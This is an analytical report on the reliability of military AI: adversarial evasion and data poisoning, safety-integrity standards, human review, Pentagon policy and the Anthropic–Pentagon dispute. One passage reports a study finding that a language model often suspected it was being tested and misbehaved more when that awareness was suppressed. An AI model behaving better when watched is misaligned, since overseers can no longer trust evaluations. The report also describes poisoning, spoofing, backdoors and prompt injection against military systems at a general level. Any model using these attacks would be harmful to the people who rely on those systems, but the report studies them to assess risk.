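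### Lohn's verdict and the lesson of radar

"Defenders appear to be losing," Lohn wrote in 2020. He argued that attackers can move faster because finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model, and that models' weaknesses are more like hardware faults than software bugs that a patch can fix. He therefore put his hopes in the system around the model, which designers can build so that one failure doesn't spread. The record since then largely supports his view of models.

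Zhang and colleagues, including Lohn, later compared the problem to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment. Success depended on how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued something new. The comparison makes a permanent fix for AI seem less necessary. They estimate that developing a countermeasure for AI would take days to weeks and sending out a software update hours. They think an enemy can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it, because it is easy to train a model against specific examples.

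Russia is painting zebra stripes on military trucks to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an AI expert at the University of Texas, who says the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures the classifier learned from. Developers can retrain the model once they have pictures of the new pattern, but Russia can then change the pattern again.

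The main weakness of the radar comparison is that an attack on an AI can be harder to notice. A radar operator can see that a screen has filled with clutter, but an AI that misses a hidden launcher reports an empty field. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that how soon an attack is discovered depends on luck and on how often people check. They want staff to monitor models for patterns of failure.

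Fast retraining also makes poisoning easier, because the new data comes from a battlefield that the enemy partly controls. Lohn points out that freezing a model stops further poisoning, but a model that keeps updating forces evasion attackers to adapt. The comparison also assumes that the defender can fail and try again. A drone unit can recover after being fooled by striped trucks for a week, but a nuclear warning system might only get one chance.

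### When several sensors help

Combining sensors helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio interceptor each miss a target 10% of the time. If their failures are independent and the system goes by majority vote, it misses the target with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If the same thing defeats all three, the figure is still 10%. The system could instead raise an alarm whenever any one sensor detects something. It would then miss only 0.1% of targets if failures were independent, but three sensors that each gave false alarms 5% of the time would together give them 14% of the time. That rule would suit an enemy with plenty of decoys.

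Zhang and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to show how a majority vote among sensors can fail. Two of the car's three types of sensor did not correctly detect the pedestrian, so the majority would have been wrong. The software also treated anything it labelled "other" as stationary. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a continuous record of each object and matches new detections to it, even when the label changes. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, and US accident investigators reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision. The crash happened without anyone trying to fool the car, and an enemy would look for conditions that confuse several sensors at once.

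### What DARPA and Congress have done

In 2019, DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack, rather than one attack at a time. The programme's teams released software for testing attacks and defences, and in 2024 DARPA began to hand GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The tools make it easier to measure a model's weaknesses, but GARD did not produce a general defence.

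A second programme, SABER, deals with military systems already in use. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025), DARPA asked industry for ways to assess how vulnerable these systems are to attacks including poisoning, physical patches and model theft. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Evidence from SABER would be more directly relevant to the argument from fragility than benchmark scores are, because it would concern whole systems rather than isolated models.

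The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, makes AI security a legal duty for the Pentagon. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI, covering risks such as data poisoning. Both sections deal with security practices but don't set a level of robustness that a model must reach.

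### Attacking the other side's AI

Each side can exploit the same weaknesses in the other's AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, and that it could do so within the law of armed conflict. Lohn sees the military benefit, but thinks the United States has the most to lose if AI is vulnerable and might gain more by encouraging restraint.

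Chinese military writers have considered such attacks too. Articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discuss "counter-AI" operations against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. These articles are evidence of what officers are thinking about, but not of what the PLA can do. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk et al., 2021) examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and found that the PLA was interested in using AI to jam and blind American sensor networks. Jamming and blinding sensors is closer to electronic warfare than to an attack on a learned model.

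Chinese experts also doubt their own military's AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found concerns about poor military data, inadequate testing, insecure networks and whether commanders could trust AI. Some of this may be lobbying for bigger budgets, and the articles appeared before the recent advances in language models. Despite these doubts, a 2026 CSET study of thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 found that the PLA sought AI for command, intelligence and targeting.

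## How reliable is reliable enough for lethal decisions

The PLA keeps ordering AI that Chinese experts distrust. This may be sensible, because a weapon that sometimes fails can still be worth having. The argument from fragility therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that lethal and nuclear decisions need more reliability than a model vulnerable to attack can provide. Testing that premise requires a standard of reliability, and engineers, lawyers and armed forces use different ones.

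### Failures by chance and failures by design

Reliability figures are usually averages over a sample of test cases, and they predict later performance only if later cases resemble the sample. An enemy doesn't pick cases at random. If a detector misses a tank in one scene out of 10,000, its average failure rate is 0.01%, but an enemy who can recreate that scene can make it fail whenever it likes. If F(x) is the chance that the system fails on input x, then

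average failure rate = E[F(x)], over the inputs of ordinary use;

failure rate under attack = max F(x), over the inputs an enemy can produce.

Even rare attacks can dominate the total. Suppose a system fails in 0.01% of ordinary engagements, an enemy attacks the model in 1% of engagements, and half of those attacks work. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 50 times the rate without attacks. The enemy also picks the moment. If a trick works only until the defender discovers it, the enemy has good reason to save it for the start of a major offensive, when failures cost the most.

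### What safety engineers demand

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares AI with the standards for aircraft, cars and other critical systems. Many of these standards use safety integrity levels, which are roughly tolerable failure rates. The levels are stricter for failures that could do more harm. The last column of the table extends one of Lohn's calculations to show how few errors the least strict level would allow a model that processes ten images a second.

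| Standard | Least strict level | Strictest level | Errors allowed at the least strict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation software | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 36 million images |
| General industrial equipment | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 3.6 billion images |
| Cars | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 36 billion images |

Lohn did the sum for aviation. Ten images a second is 36,000 an hour, or 36 million in 1,000 hours, so the model needs an accuracy of

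1 − 1 ÷ 36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997.

The accuracy figures he compared with this date from 2020, when the best models put the right label first for somewhat under 90% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. Models have improved since, but one that got 1% of images wrong would make 360,000 times as many errors as the lowest aviation level allows. Cutting its errors to a tenth would still leave 36,000 times as many.

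The calculation overstates the problem because it counts every mislabelled image as a failure of the whole system. A drone following a truck can mislabel several frames without attacking anything else. Lohn himself points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The car standard lets designers reach its strictest level by combining two independent components that each meet only a lower level. Designers can also let a person intervene or limit where the system operates, such as by keeping self-driving cars out of snow. Armies have less freedom to limit where they use a system, because the enemy also influences where and when they fight.

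Whether a system meets a standard also depends on whether engineers count failures per use or per hour. For equipment that operates rarely, the industrial standard sets limits per use, from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. A missile whose image model fails 5% of the time would meet the least strict of these limits, but the same model running continuously would fail every hourly standard. Even within aviation, Lohn's examples put missile launch and friend-or-foe identification in the top two levels and weapons targeting in lower ones. He offers the levels only as a rough guide, because some standards, including the US military's own, do not assign numerical failure rates to software. So there is no single engineering threshold for lethal decisions that AI can be shown to miss.

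Lohn treats vulnerability to attack as partly separate from certification. He writes that any car enthusiast can drain the brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle as a result. The comparison works for civilian products because the law deters most saboteurs, but it works badly in war, where enemies try to make systems fail and the law permits camouflage and decoys. A military standard therefore has to include deliberate attacks that a civilian standard can leave to the police.

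### Failures that testers cannot foresee

Holland Michel (2021) raises a more fundamental objection in *Known Unknowns*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its developers used. Such data are hard to collect in war because conditions change and enemies interfere. He concludes that some failures are inevitable and that nobody can anticipate what they will be. In a release from UNIDIR (2021), he said that all complex weapons fail, but autonomous systems are unique in that "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

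Inevitable failures may still be rare, so this doesn't show that autonomous weapons fail too often. It does cast doubt on any claim to know how often they will fail. If failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs about

T = 3 ÷ λ

hours without a failure. For one failure in 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months for a single machine. For one in a billion, it is 3 billion hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but the answer holds only if the test conditions match those of use, which is exactly what Holland Michel doubts.

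Language models may also behave better in tests than in use, even when no enemy interferes. The CNAS working paper *Off Target* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test over 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of war, treats unpredictability as a legal problem. That law forbids attacks that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective, and requires commanders to judge the likely harm to civilians beforehand. A commander who can't foresee what will trigger a weapon, or where, can't make that judgement. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and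 it repeated the call to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on where and when forces may use the rest and what they may target with them.

The ICRC's argument is narrower than the argument from fragility. The law doesn't require that a weapon never miss, and artillery often does. An autonomous weapon that attacks only warships, in a small area of open sea and for a few minutes, might be predictable enough even if its image model is easy to fool, while a weapon using the same model over a city might not be. The argument is most persuasive where a deceived weapon would hit civilians rather than waste its warhead on a decoy.

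Campaigners raise objections that better engineering wouldn't necessarily resolve. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects to the mass collection of personal data for choosing targets. More accurate targeting could make that problem worse if it required more data. These are reasons to restrict autonomous weapons, but they don't support the third premise, because they would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

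### People as the benchmark and as the check

Supporters of military AI reply that people make mistakes too. Lohn accepts that engineers have spent a century designing critical systems around fallible humans. He also cites an older speech-recognition program that got 3.1% of the words wrong on one set of clearly read sentences, compared with 5% for people. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong and people got 11.8% wrong. Newer programs are better, but the example shows why a machine that beats people in good conditions could still do worse than them on the battlefield.

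Even if an AI model and human operators had the same error rate, the risks would differ. A thousand drones running the same model share its blind spots, so one disguise may fool all of them, while a disguise that fools one human sentry may not fool another. Lohn similarly argues that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against a failure across the whole fleet. Testers can, however, examine one model far more thoroughly than they could examine every operator.

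A second reply is that people can check the AI's output. Suppose an AI proposes a wrong target 1% of the time. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 0.1% of proposals lead to a wrongful strike. If they catch only one in ten, 0.9% do, which is little better than no review. The value of the check depends on whether the reviewers have enough time and some information that didn't come from the AI.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were "in the loop" both times, but that automation contributed to their misunderstanding of what the system was doing. British investigators found that the battery had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. A crew that relies on the machine's label has little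 to check it against, whereas Stanislav Petrov could check the Soviet satellites' false alarm against radar.

The Patriot followed programmed rules rather than a learned model, and no enemy had tricked it, so the shootdowns don't show that AI would make a human check fail more often. They are good evidence that a human check can fail, but they don't show how often it does. In 1991, the Patriot made the opposite mistake when a timing error in its software let through an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Making crews slower to fire would prevent some friendly-fire deaths but risk more deaths from missiles that get through.

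The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in 2026 that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when machines work faster than people can think. It also argued that autonomy is most useful when an enemy has cut communications, which is also when nobody can stop a mistake. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. This would prevent automatic approval at machine speed, but wouldn't give the operator any independent evidence. ARI also proposes certifying robustness before the Pentagon signs a contract, which deals more directly with the model.

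### What the Pentagon requires

The third reply is that waiting has drawbacks. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare against remotely piloted systems in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons. If the alternative is a drone that loses its link and crashes, an AI that can be fooled may still be an improvement. This reply is strong for attack drones but weak for nuclear advice, because people already do that job.

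The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, applies the argument much more widely. Its AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026, tells the armed forces to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and it doesn't mention poisoning or spoofing. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also calls for vendors' newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release. Even if one copy ran for all 720 of those hours without failing, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than once every 240 hours on average.

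The Pentagon's policy on weapons is more cautious. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must make any AI in these weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, which would help if an enemy kept changing its disguises. Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, and they can need a new review if the countermeasures expected from the enemy change substantially.

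The directive sets no maximum failure rate for weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and assigns an official to oversee how minimum thresholds are set. Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a program has to count failures that an enemy causes.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that testing would "ensure" performance against adaptive adversaries. In his 2023 CNAS notes on the revised directive, Scharre called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that an enemy won't find a new attack.

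The directive has gaps. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones that guide themselves to a target an operator has picked, don't need those reviews, although the testing rules still apply. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out software such as Maven that recommends targets. A wrong recommendation can kill just as many people if the people checking it approve it.

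In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but it is not clear whether the Pentagon has done so. The memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for AI that is reliable and robust, including outside its intended operating conditions. It orders standard testing methods for national-security AI but sets no pass mark. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

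The Pentagon is planning for many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for unmanned systems should reach initial capability by October 2027.

### Faster adoption, a refusal and a war

In his March 2026 article for CNAS, Scharre thinks the United States must adopt AI faster to remain the leading military power, and he blames slow procurement and military culture, rather than ethical worries, for holding adoption back. He still accepts much of the case against military AI. He warns that enemies could poison training data, plant backdoors, use prompt injection, or leave false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines", and writes that assurance, the work of establishing that a system can be trusted, "will need to catch up".

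His best argument for assurance is a military one. After the second Patriot shootdown, he writes, US forces effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. When a weapon is unreliable, an army can therefore lose the use of its reliable functions too. But if adoption comes first and assurance follows later, forces will rely on systems for a while without knowing how they fail, and an enemy may learn before they do.

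Hegseth's strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. CNAS's working paper traces the dispute partly to different views about how to handle unreliable models, and warns that many national-security uses will leave little or no room for unreliability.

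Amodei's objection resembles the third premise, but it concerns the models of the time and doesn't depend on enemy attacks. It carries some weight because a supplier was limiting the sale of its own product, though it is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate. The June memorandum later ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many people see this order as a response to Anthropic.

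US forces used AI in the war with Iran despite the dispute. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages. ARI cites press reports that Claude was part of the Maven software used in the campaign.

These figures show that commanders found AI useful, but not that it was reliable. The number of strikes measures output, and a system that quickly proposed wrong targets would raise it too. If AI had proposed all 13,000 targets with a 1% error rate, and reviewers had caught nine in ten errors, 13 wrongful strikes would have remained. The real rates are not public. ARI reports targeting errors in the campaign but does not show that AI caused them. The war also reveals little about robustness unless Iran seriously tried to deceive the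 models. To judge the AI's reliability, investigators would need to know which targets it proposed, which of those were wrong, and how well analysts would have done without it on the same intelligence.
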